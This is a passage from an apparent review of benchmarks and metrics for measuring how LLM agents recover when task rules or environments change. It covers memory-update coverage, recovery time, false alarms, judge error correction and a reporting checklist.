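| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Saved experience raised every model's task score, and the average across all 20 models rose from 18.4 to 59.8. Part of this gain comes from the budgets, which were meant to make it difficult to work without notes.

No model recorded more than 37.63% of the required updates after the first affected task. The models also ranked differently on early and later updating. GPT-6 Astra ranked second in recovery timeliness but tenth in update coverage.

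### Missing a change or not having seen it

Low update coverage doesn't mean that agents ignored most of the changes they saw. The first task after a change may not require everything that changed, so the agent may have had no reason to look at the rest. The file system, where the researchers could trace what agents had looked up, gives an idea of how much this matters. They followed 122 folder locations that agents had recorded correctly before the change:

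| State of the new location | After task 7 | After task 8 | After task 9 | After task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the notes | 13 | 59 | 91 | 92 |
| Looked up, but never recorded correctly | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Recorded correctly, then lost | 0 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| No lookup found | 101 | 54 | 14 | 4 |

After task 7, the first affected task, agents had apparently not looked up 101 of the 122 new locations. By task 10, they had looked up 118, and for 104 of those, the notes were correct by the end of the task in which agents looked them up. In this application, update coverage mostly measured how soon agents came across the new information, because they usually recorded it once they had.

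The remaining errors match the two dangers in the folder example. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B saved new folder identifiers in one file but left the old ones in another, so its notes contradicted each other. Qwen3.8-Max recorded the new identifiers after task 8, but they were missing from its notes after task 10.

Outdated notes were a bigger problem than lost ones. In 487 cases across eight applications, an agent had recorded everything that was about to change and at least one related fact that would stay true. The notes in these cases contained 21% of the new information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth, but they still contained 88% to 91% of the facts that remained true. These agents could choose when to edit their notes, which may be why they lost less than the agents that Zhang and colleagues required to revise theirs repeatedly.

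An agent can also work harder after a change without updating its notes. In the first affected task, GPT-5.5 took more rounds of tool calls than before but tried to edit its saved experience slightly less often, 0.97 times on average compared with 1.08. An evaluator needs the series of tasks to see that the agent may have to work around the same change again, since a single run would show only that it had done so once.

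In the two applications where the researchers could match notes to requests, agents fulfilled 95% of requests when their notes contained everything needed and 71% when something was missing. Most of the difference came from requests that the agent never submitted. The comparison used requests from the same task and model, but some requests may still have been harder than others.

### Early and late changes

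Later changes appeared to do less harm. In series with two changes, the average score over the first four affected tasks was 55.9 after the first change and 62.2 after the second. In series with three changes, it was 68.6 after the first, 70.5 after the second and 72.5 after the third.

The researchers don't interpret this as faster recovery because both the tasks and the content of the changes differed. The figures for three changes also come from only two applications, carbon credits and railway tickets. Agents with saved experience tend to do better as a series goes on, which could raise the later scores even if the agents recovered no faster. Among applications with a single change, agents did not consistently benefit more from saved experience when the change came later.

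The type of change seemed to affect how long the harm lasted. When things moved or had new names, the benefit of saved experience fell by 36 points in the first affected task but was almost back to its old level by the fourth. When a different tool or sequence of tools became necessary, the benefit fell by 37 points and was still 9 points below its old level by the fourth. The tool changes were in only two applications, so the slower recovery could be due to those applications as much as the type of change.

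### Turning fixed tests into chains of versions

ReScopeBench's researchers wrote their series from scratch. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoArena*, instead extended existing material into chains of related tasks. Their benchmark has three parts:

| Part | Source | Size | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Terminal-Bench, a set of terminal tasks | 89 chains, 441 tasks | Files, commands, software versions and policies |
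| Software | The history of 12 code repositories | 50 chains, 493 steps | The code that the agent has to extend |
| Preferences | PersonaMem-v2, a test of memory for users' preferences | 10 simulated users, 505 questions | What the user likes |

For each terminal task, the researchers listed what a solution depends on, such as file locations and commands, and planned changes that kept the goal the same. They built each version on the previous one, so earlier changes remained, and ran a reference solution to confirm that the task was still possible. In one chain, the agent sets up a server that publishes a web page whenever a user uploads it. In later versions, the server reads pages from a different folder, then the permissions become stricter, and finally uploads must go to a different branch of the repository.

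Nothing changes while the agent works on a terminal version. Each version has its own instructions, which may reveal part of the change, whereas ReScopeBench's agents get no notice. The preference questions are less like a rule change because they test what an agent remembers about a person. For example, one simulated user likes intense hiking, avoids it after an injury, and later prefers gentle walks.

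Xu and colleagues report step accuracy, the share of individual tasks that an agent solves, and chain accuracy. For terminal tasks and preferences, a chain counts only if the agent gets every step right. For software, the score is the share of the chain that it completes before its first failure. They also tested EvoMem, their own memory method. The averages across eight models were:

| Part | Step accuracy | With EvoMem | Chain accuracy | With EvoMem |
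|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 43.6% | 46.0% | 21.5% | 27.6% |
| Software | 27.9% | 28.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Preferences | 47.3% | 49.0% | 40.0% | 43.2% |

Average step accuracy without EvoMem was 39.6%. EvoMem raised step accuracy by 1.5 points and chain accuracy by 3.7 points. The paper's text gives slightly different averages for software and preferences.

Xu and colleagues interpret the low chain accuracy as a sign that agents struggle to stay reliable as an environment changes. But any chain is harder to complete than a single step, even if nothing changes. If an agent solved each terminal task with a probability of 43.6%, independently of the others, it would complete only 1.6% of five-step chains. The actual figure is 21.5%, probably because some chains are easy throughout and others are hard. The study lacks a control in which agents attempt the original task repeatedly with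 no changes.

### What EvoMem adds

Many memory systems keep only the latest version of a note. EvoMem also keeps a history of edits. When the agent revises a note, EvoMem stores the old text, the new text, the reason for the edit and the evidence behind it. At the next task, the agent gets its current notes and any relevant edits. In the folder example, the agent would see the new location, and when and why the old one stopped working. This would help if the folder later moved back.

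In the terminal and software tests, the agents without EvoMem had no lasting notes, so the gains could come from having any notes rather than from keeping this history. Only the preference test compares EvoMem with an ordinary memory system, and there EvoMem raised step accuracy by 1.7 points.

The effect of EvoMem also varied between models. GPT-5.5 had the largest gain, with its chain accuracy on terminal tasks rising from 31.8% to 45.5%. On software tasks, the share of steps solved fell by over two percentage points for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi-K2.6, and GLM-5.1 lost almost three points on preferences.

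Keeping old versions of notes can confuse an agent. EvoMem improved GPT-5.5's answers to most kinds of preference question, but lowered its accuracy from 50.9% to 46.6% on questions about how a preference had developed over time. Xu and colleagues suggest that the history can make it less clear which preference is current.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Testing an agent on a series of tasks lets an evaluator see what it carries from one task to the next, but gives the evaluator less control over the conditions in later tasks. In ReScopeBench, the effects of an agent's actions persist between tasks. If one agent books two cinema seats and another fails to, the second agent has more free seats to choose from later. Two agents can therefore face different situations in nominally the same task, and so can one model in its two series. Each model also went through each series only once per condition,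 so chance differences between runs are hard to estimate.

After each step of EvoArena's software test, the evaluator discards the agent's code and applies the correct solution, so every agent starts the next step with the same code. The drawback is that agents never have to deal with their own mistakes from earlier steps, as they would in real use.

Agents also write different notes, so they don't have the same outdated information when a rule changes. An evaluator can control for this by supplying the notes. *When Does Memory Help?* plants outdated and contradictory records at known rates to measure the harm they do. *STALE* (2026) tests whether a model recognises, without being told explicitly, that a new observation has made an older memory invalid. These designs make it easier to compare how agents handle bad notes, but they don't test how well agents write their own.

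Programs grade the tasks in ReScopeBench, but scoring the free-form notes requires judgement, so GPT-6 Astra checks whether they contain each required statement. It is one of the 20 models tested, but it isn't shown which model wrote the notes. GPT-6.1 Sol, another of the 20, scored all the notes again and agreed on about 99% of the decisions. Both judges come from OpenAI and used the same scoring instructions, so they could make the same errors. The researchers therefore describe the agreement as evidence of consistency, not as independent validation.

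The judge also checks only for the required statements. It gives no credit for a statement that the notes contradict elsewhere, but it doesn't lower the score for false notes on other subjects. For simple facts, such as the location of a folder, an evaluator could replace the judge with a program by requiring the agent to save them in fixed fields. This would make scoring more reliable, but the agent would then know what to write down.

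## Scoring adaptation

A success rate measures how often an agent was right, but not when. Suppose two agents take the parcel test with two bays, where the rule changes at parcel 21. Both have learned the old rule, and both make six errors on the last 20 parcels, a success rate of 70%. Agent 1 gets parcels 21 to 26 wrong and the rest right. Agent 2 gets parcels 21, 25, 29, 32, 36 and 40 wrong. A warehouse could rely on Agent 1 from parcel 27 onwards, but could never fully rely on Agent 2.

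To tell them apart, the evaluator needs a criterion for recovery. Here, an agent has recovered once it starts a streak of eight correct choices, and its recovery time is the number of parcels between the change point and the start of that streak.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after the change | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery time (eight correct in a row) | 6 parcels | Not within 20 parcels |
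| Recovery time if three in a row were enough | 6 parcels | 1 parcel |
| Perseverative errors | 5 | 5 |
| Errors after three correct choices in a row under the new rule | 0 | 5 |

With a criterion of three, Agent 2 would look like the faster learner. A short criterion is also easy to meet by luck. An agent that picks bays at random has a 79% chance of getting three right in a row in 20 parcels, but only a 3% chance of getting eight. A long criterion can miss late adaptation, because an agent that starts following the new rule at parcel 34 or later can't make eight correct choices before the test ends.

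Both agents have five perseverative errors because, with only two bays, every error except the unavoidable one on parcel 21 matches the old rule. The agents differ in the last row, the measure that Haznitrama and colleagues call failure to maintain set, which shows that Agent 2 found the new rule but kept slipping back. Perseverative errors are more informative with four bays, because an error may match neither rule.

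### Five scores

An evaluator needs at least five scores to describe how an agent adapts:

| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Performance before the change | Had the agent learned the old rule? |
| Loss relative to the no-change control | How much harm did the change do? |
| Recovery time | How soon did the agent reliably follow the new rule, if it ever did? |
| Identification | Did the agent know what had changed? |
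| False alarms | Does the agent also abandon rules that still work? |

Let *k* be the change point, *w* the number of steps scored before it, and *m* the number of correct choices in a row that count as recovery. Let *A* be the success rate over a fixed window after the change, and *C* the success rate over the same steps in the control. Then

```
performance before  = (correct choices in the last w steps before k) / w
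loss                = C − A
recovery time       = (first step of m correct choices in a row, from k on) − k
identification      = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
false-alarm rate    = (times the agent drops a working rule in the control)
                      / (steps in the control)
```

If Agent 1 gets 19 of the last 20 parcels right in the control, the change cost it 25 points, not 30.

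Precision is the share of the agent's reported changes that are real, and recall is the share of real changes that it reports. If two of the four bays exchange colours, an agent that correctly names one bay's new colour and omits the other has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, which gives an identification score of 67%. All three numbers are worth reporting. When Wang and colleagues scored their agents' reports this way, Qwen3.8-27B had a precision of 66.9% and a recall of 23.1%, so most of the changes it reported were real, but it missed most of what had changed. The evaluator should ask for these reports after the run or in a copy of the saved session.

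Researchers used similar scores before they tested language models in this way. *NovelGym* (2024), a toolkit for testing agents in open worlds, proposes five: final performance before the change, the immediate impact, the time to adapt, final performance afterwards, and how quickly the agent then solves the task compared with before. None of them covers false alarms. *Tracking Drift* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, adds up the performance lost relative to a run without changes, and counts an agent as recovered when it returns to its earlier level. This recovery criterion is less suitable for comparing agents, because an agent that did badly before the change only has to return to a low level, while a strong agent may never return to its earlier level if the new task is harder.

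In a noisy test, the evaluator should score the agent's choices, not the bays' responses. If the bays reject a fifth of correctly sorted parcels, even an agent that sorts every parcel correctly has only a 17% chance of getting the next eight all accepted.

### Runs that never recover

An average recovery time can be misleading when some runs have no recovery to time. Suppose two models each take the parcel test ten times:

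| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery times | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7 and four runs without recovery | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| Average over the runs that recovered | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Median over all runs | 6 | 6 |
| Share of runs that recovered | 60% | 100% |

Model X looks faster on average, although it only matched Model Y in six runs and failed in four where Model Y recovered. The evaluator should therefore report the share of runs that recovered, along with the median recovery time over all runs, counting a run without recovery as longer than any other. If fewer than half of the runs recover, the median is "more than 12 parcels", since 12 is the longest recovery time measurable with a window of 20 and a criterion of eight. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* gives a score of zero to agents that never recover, which avoids the problem with the average but combines slow and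 failed recoveries in a single number.

Runs may also stop at different times, for instance because an agent ends its work early. The Kaplan–Meier method, which comes from medical statistics, can handle this. Let *nᵢ* be the number of runs still going and not yet recovered just before step *i*, and *dᵢ* the number that recover at that step. The estimated share of runs that have not recovered by step *t* is

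```
S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × ... × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)
```

The method assumes that runs stop for reasons unrelated to how well they were recovering. This assumption matters in *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026), a robotics paper that uses Kaplan–Meier curves for the time a robot takes to recover from a disturbance. The paper treats a run that fails within half a second as one whose recovery was not observed, and it calculates the median only from observed recoveries. A robot that often fails immediately could therefore appear to recover faster than it does.

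### False alarms

An agent that announces a change at every step will never miss one, so a short detection delay is meaningful only alongside a false-alarm rate. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) simulates a detector that flags a failing tool after 1.1 to 1.2 steps on average. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, which it says anyone deciding whether to deploy such a detector would need.

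In the parcel test's control, the old rule never stops working, so any switch away from it is a false alarm. An agent loses one acceptance if it sends a single parcel to the wrong bay to check the rule, but many if it switches and stays there. Reporting both the number of false alarms and the number of acceptances lost to them is therefore useful. In a noisy test, the reference player's false alarms in the same control should appear next to the agent's.

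The false alarm rate also needs a unit, and *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* uses false alarms per step. If an agent has a 2% chance of a false alarm on each parcel, it will have at least one in 33% of runs of 20 parcels and in 55% of runs of 40, even though the rate per step is the same.

Some older tests combined detection and false alarms in one score. In SAIL-ON, a research programme on agents that meet unexpected changes, evaluators counted a detection as correct only if no false alarm had come before it. Both *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), about an agent that plays Monopoly, and *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, use this measure. It penalises agents that raise constant alarms but also depends on when the change occurs. The agent with the 2% false-alarm rate could correctly detect at most 67% of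 changes if they came at parcel 21, and 50% if they came at parcel 35. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) avoids this dependence on timing by measuring false alarms separately, in the unchanged environment.

### AgentChangeBench

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, October 2025) uses recovery time as one of its main scores. Its agents serve simulated customers who change their requests during a conversation. The abstract gives 2,835 task sequences, while the body describes 315 tasks: 50 in banking, 100 for an airline and 165 in retail. The larger figure may count repeated runs, since it is exactly nine times the smaller one.

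AgentChangeBench changes the user's goal and not the environment's rules, since the agent's tools keep working as before. Each task has a list of goals. In one task, a simulated customer asks the agent to unlock a bank card and then to dispute a charge of $149.99. The customer moves to the next goal after four turns on the same one, after a helpful step, or when the agent asks if there is anything else. Customers often state the new request openly. They have five personalities, from a polite one who wants step-by-step help to a suspicious one who demands proof.

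Its four measures are:

| Measure | How it works |
|---|---|
| Task success | 0.25 × information given + 0.45 × correct actions + 0.30 × compliance with policy and expected behaviour |
| Tool efficiency | 0.6 × share of tool calls that worked + 0.4 × share with valid inputs |
| Redundancy | Share of tool calls that repeat an identical call within three turns, or exceed a limit of two calls to the same function |
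| Recovery time | Turns from the new request until the agent acknowledges it, until it calls a relevant tool, and until it achieves the new goal |

If the customer changes the request at turn 10, and the agent acknowledges the change at turn 12, calls a relevant tool at turn 13 and finishes at turn 15, its recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns. The separate recovery rate is less demanding, because a change counts as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new request and doesn't hand the customer over to a human, even if the agent never achieves the new goal.

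These were the results on the newly written airline and retail tasks:

| Domain and model | Task success | Recovery rate | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 59.5% | 92.2% | 13.5% |
| Airline, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.9% | 79.2% | 24.1% |
| Airline, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0% | 48.6% | 14.5% |
| Retail, GPT-4o | 50.7% | 88.0% | 89.1% |
| Retail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.6% | 89.5% | 65.4% |
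| Retail, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3% | 53.5% | 66.5% |

The model results are outdated because developers have since replaced all three models, which date from 2024 or 2025, but the differences between the measures are still informative. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o had the highest recovery rate but succeeded less often than Claude. In retail, the two had nearly the same recovery rate, but their success rates differed by 29 points. Acknowledging a new request is evidently a poor predictor of completing it, so "recovered" would be a better label for agents that achieve the new goal.

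Only the redundancy measure revealed that GPT-4o kept repeating identical lookups in retail. Tool efficiency was less useful because an average of 98.6% of calls had valid inputs, so the score could hardly vary. The paper also gives conflicting recovery rates for one type of customer, 75.6% in the table and 92.2% in the text, so small differences between groups shouldn't carry much weight.

A test of changed rules could use the same three recovery times. It would record when the agent first mentions a problem, when it first takes an action suited to the new rule, and when it starts to succeed reliably. These would correspond roughly to noticing, diagnosing and acting.

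### When a small loss doesn't mean adaptation

An agent with a low success rate before the change can lose only a few percentage points, so the drop in points can understate how much the change hurt it. On the Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that Singh and colleagues changed, Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell by 14 points and GPT-5.4-mini's by 29, but Mistral-Large-3 lost two-thirds of its original rate and GPT-5.4-mini lost less than two-fifths. Reporting the rates before and after the change lets readers calculate both the absolute and relative drops.

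The evaluator can also add a version that weak agents can partly solve. In two of *EvoBelief*'s key-and-door environments, an agent that relied on its prior expectations scored close to zero, so the hidden switch could hardly lower its score. A third environment kept the misleading key and the switch, but the same agent could solve about half of the episodes, so comparisons there are less likely to reflect only its low starting score.

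Some agents show no drop in score because they never encounter the change. In one version of the machine experiment by Alderete and colleagues, the rule changed after five successes. The plain agent answered correctly in all 50 runs, but only three of them contained any evidence of the new rule. An evaluator should therefore report how many runs reached the change and how many then produced a result under the new rule.

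An agent can also succeed by trying everything. In Ye's test, GPT-5.5 completed most turns after a change while it kept calling the groups of tools that no longer worked. An agent like this has a high success rate but wastes many actions. AgentChangeBench's redundancy measure would detect an agent that repeats one call five times, but it could miss one that tries five different tools once each. Counting all actions per completed task detects both behaviors.

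### Ratios and products

Ratios become unstable when the denominator is small. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, saved experience multiplied GPT-5.4's task score by 166, because the score without saved experience was only 0.09. Gemini 4 Argon's score roughly tripled. Ranking the models by this ratio would put GPT-5.4 far ahead, although its final score was less than a fifth of Gemini's. The recovery fraction, which divides the gain from disclosing a change by the adaptation gap, has the same weakness. If the gap is 2 points and disclosure adds 3, the fraction is 150%. Values above 100% or below zero are a warning sign. The differences in points should always appear next to the ratio.

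The Monopoly test used a more stable ratio, dividing each agent's win rate after the change by a baseline agent's win rate before it. Because all agents shared this denominator, a small one would raise every score but wouldn't change their order.

Ye's product measure, like any score that requires success on every task in a series, falls with each added change even if the agent adapts equally well each time. Reporting success separately for each change shows whether the agent becomes less adaptable.

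### Errors by language-model judges

A program can grade the parcels, but evaluators often use another language model to judge open-ended work or an agent's explanation of what changed. These judges may be more lenient towards some agents than others. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with expert labels on 1,106 runs by four web agents. One judge, based on GPT-4o, accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on the agent. On the same tasks, stronger agents' failures tended to be more convincing.

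A judge's errors can create a difference between agents where there is none. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs and the judge accepts 95% of each agent's successes. If it also accepts 5% of one agent's failures and 18% of the other's, their measured success rates will be 50% and 56.5%.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that evaluators should use a judge's known error rates to correct the score instead of only reporting them. If the judge accepts a share *s* of successes and a share *f* of failures, the corrected rate is

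```
corrected success rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)
```

For the more convincing agent, this gives (0.565 − 0.18) / (0.95 − 0.18), or 50%. If the evaluator had measured *f* only on the other agent and used that 5%, the result would be 57%, which is less accurate than the uncorrected 56.5%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) cautions against assuming that a judge's error rates carry over from one agent to another, and recommends auditing a random sample of runs.

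Adaptation may be especially hard for judges to score, since recovering from a change often takes extra steps. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that judges in one benchmark treated longer and more complex series of actions as evidence of success, even when the agents had changed nothing. Some judges are more reliable. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the most accurate of 30 combinations of method and model had a balanced accuracy of 90.9%, and its success rates for 24 agents had a 0.97 correlation with human ratings. This is good evidence that some judges can rank agents on ordinary tasks, but an evaluator would still have to check them on runs where the rules change.

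### Few runs and different harnesses

An agent that recovers in 14 of 20 runs has a measured recovery rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 85%. The 20 parcels after the change are not 20 independent results, because one late switch to the new rule can cause six errors in a row.

Scores on large benchmarks also vary between runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 60,000 attempts at programming tasks in which scores from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), an evaluator needs about nine passes per agent to reliably detect a difference of two points, and 36 to detect a difference of one point.

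Comparing how much two agents lose after a change takes more passes than comparing a single rate for each agent, because each loss is a difference between two measured rates. If all four rates have equal and independent noise, detecting a two-point difference between the losses takes about 18 passes per agent with the change and 18 without it. Branching both conditions from the same saved session can reduce the number of passes needed.

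The harness can matter as much as the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cautions that such gaps mean little unless they exceed the difference between two runs in the same harness. It finds real effects for some pairs of model and harness, but which harness is better depends on the model.

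Rankings can change with the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well rankings from different harnesses agree, with values ranging from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another and wide uncertainty. It recommends testing several harnesses to compare models. Someone who will use only one combination of model and harness can test just that combination.

A harness can also do part of the adapting. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) finds that models tie when the harness handles every critical step, including the response to faults, and that differences appear when the models must do this themselves. In a test of changed rules, a harness that silently retries failed calls or switches to a backup tool could hide the failures that the agent needs to see. Identical scores for models of very different ability would be a reason to check for this.

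### A reporting checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) provides a general checklist for agent tests, covering tasks, grading and reporting. The paper applies the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks and reports flaws that could misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms. The list below covers what a test with a rule change should also report, with invented results for one agent on the parcel test.

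| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change | The old rule, the new rule and what stays fixed | The bays swap colours; the goal, labels and messages stay the same |
| Timing | The trigger and the number of steps scored afterwards | Parcel 21; 20 parcels |
| Notice | The exact words the agent receives about the change | None |
| Exposure | Runs that reached the change and produced a result under the new rule | 20 of 20 |
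| Reference players | Scores of simple scripts after the change | Never switches: 0 of 20; swaps after each rejection: 19 of 20 |
| Performance before | Success just before the change, and the level of chance | 98% over the last ten parcels; chance is 50% |
| Loss | Success with and without the change over the same steps | 70% and 97%, a loss of 27 points |
| Recovery | The criterion, the share of runs that met it and the median over all runs | Eight correct choices in a row; 14 of 20 runs; 6 parcels |
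| Errors | Perseverative errors, and errors after the agent had found the new rule | 5.0 and 0.6 per run |
| Identification | When the evaluator asked, with precision and recall | After the run; 90% and 75% |
| False alarms | The number in the control and the steps it covers | 2 in 400 parcels |
| Effort | Actions per run and any budget | One attempt per parcel |
| Grading | Program or judge; for a judge, its error rates for each agent | Program for parcels; human check of all explanations |
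| Uncertainty | Runs per condition, confidence intervals and any excluded runs | 20 with the change and 20 without; recovery rate 48% to 85%; none excluded |
| System | Model version, reasoning setting, harness version, automatic retries and the history the agent keeps | All listed; retries off; full history |
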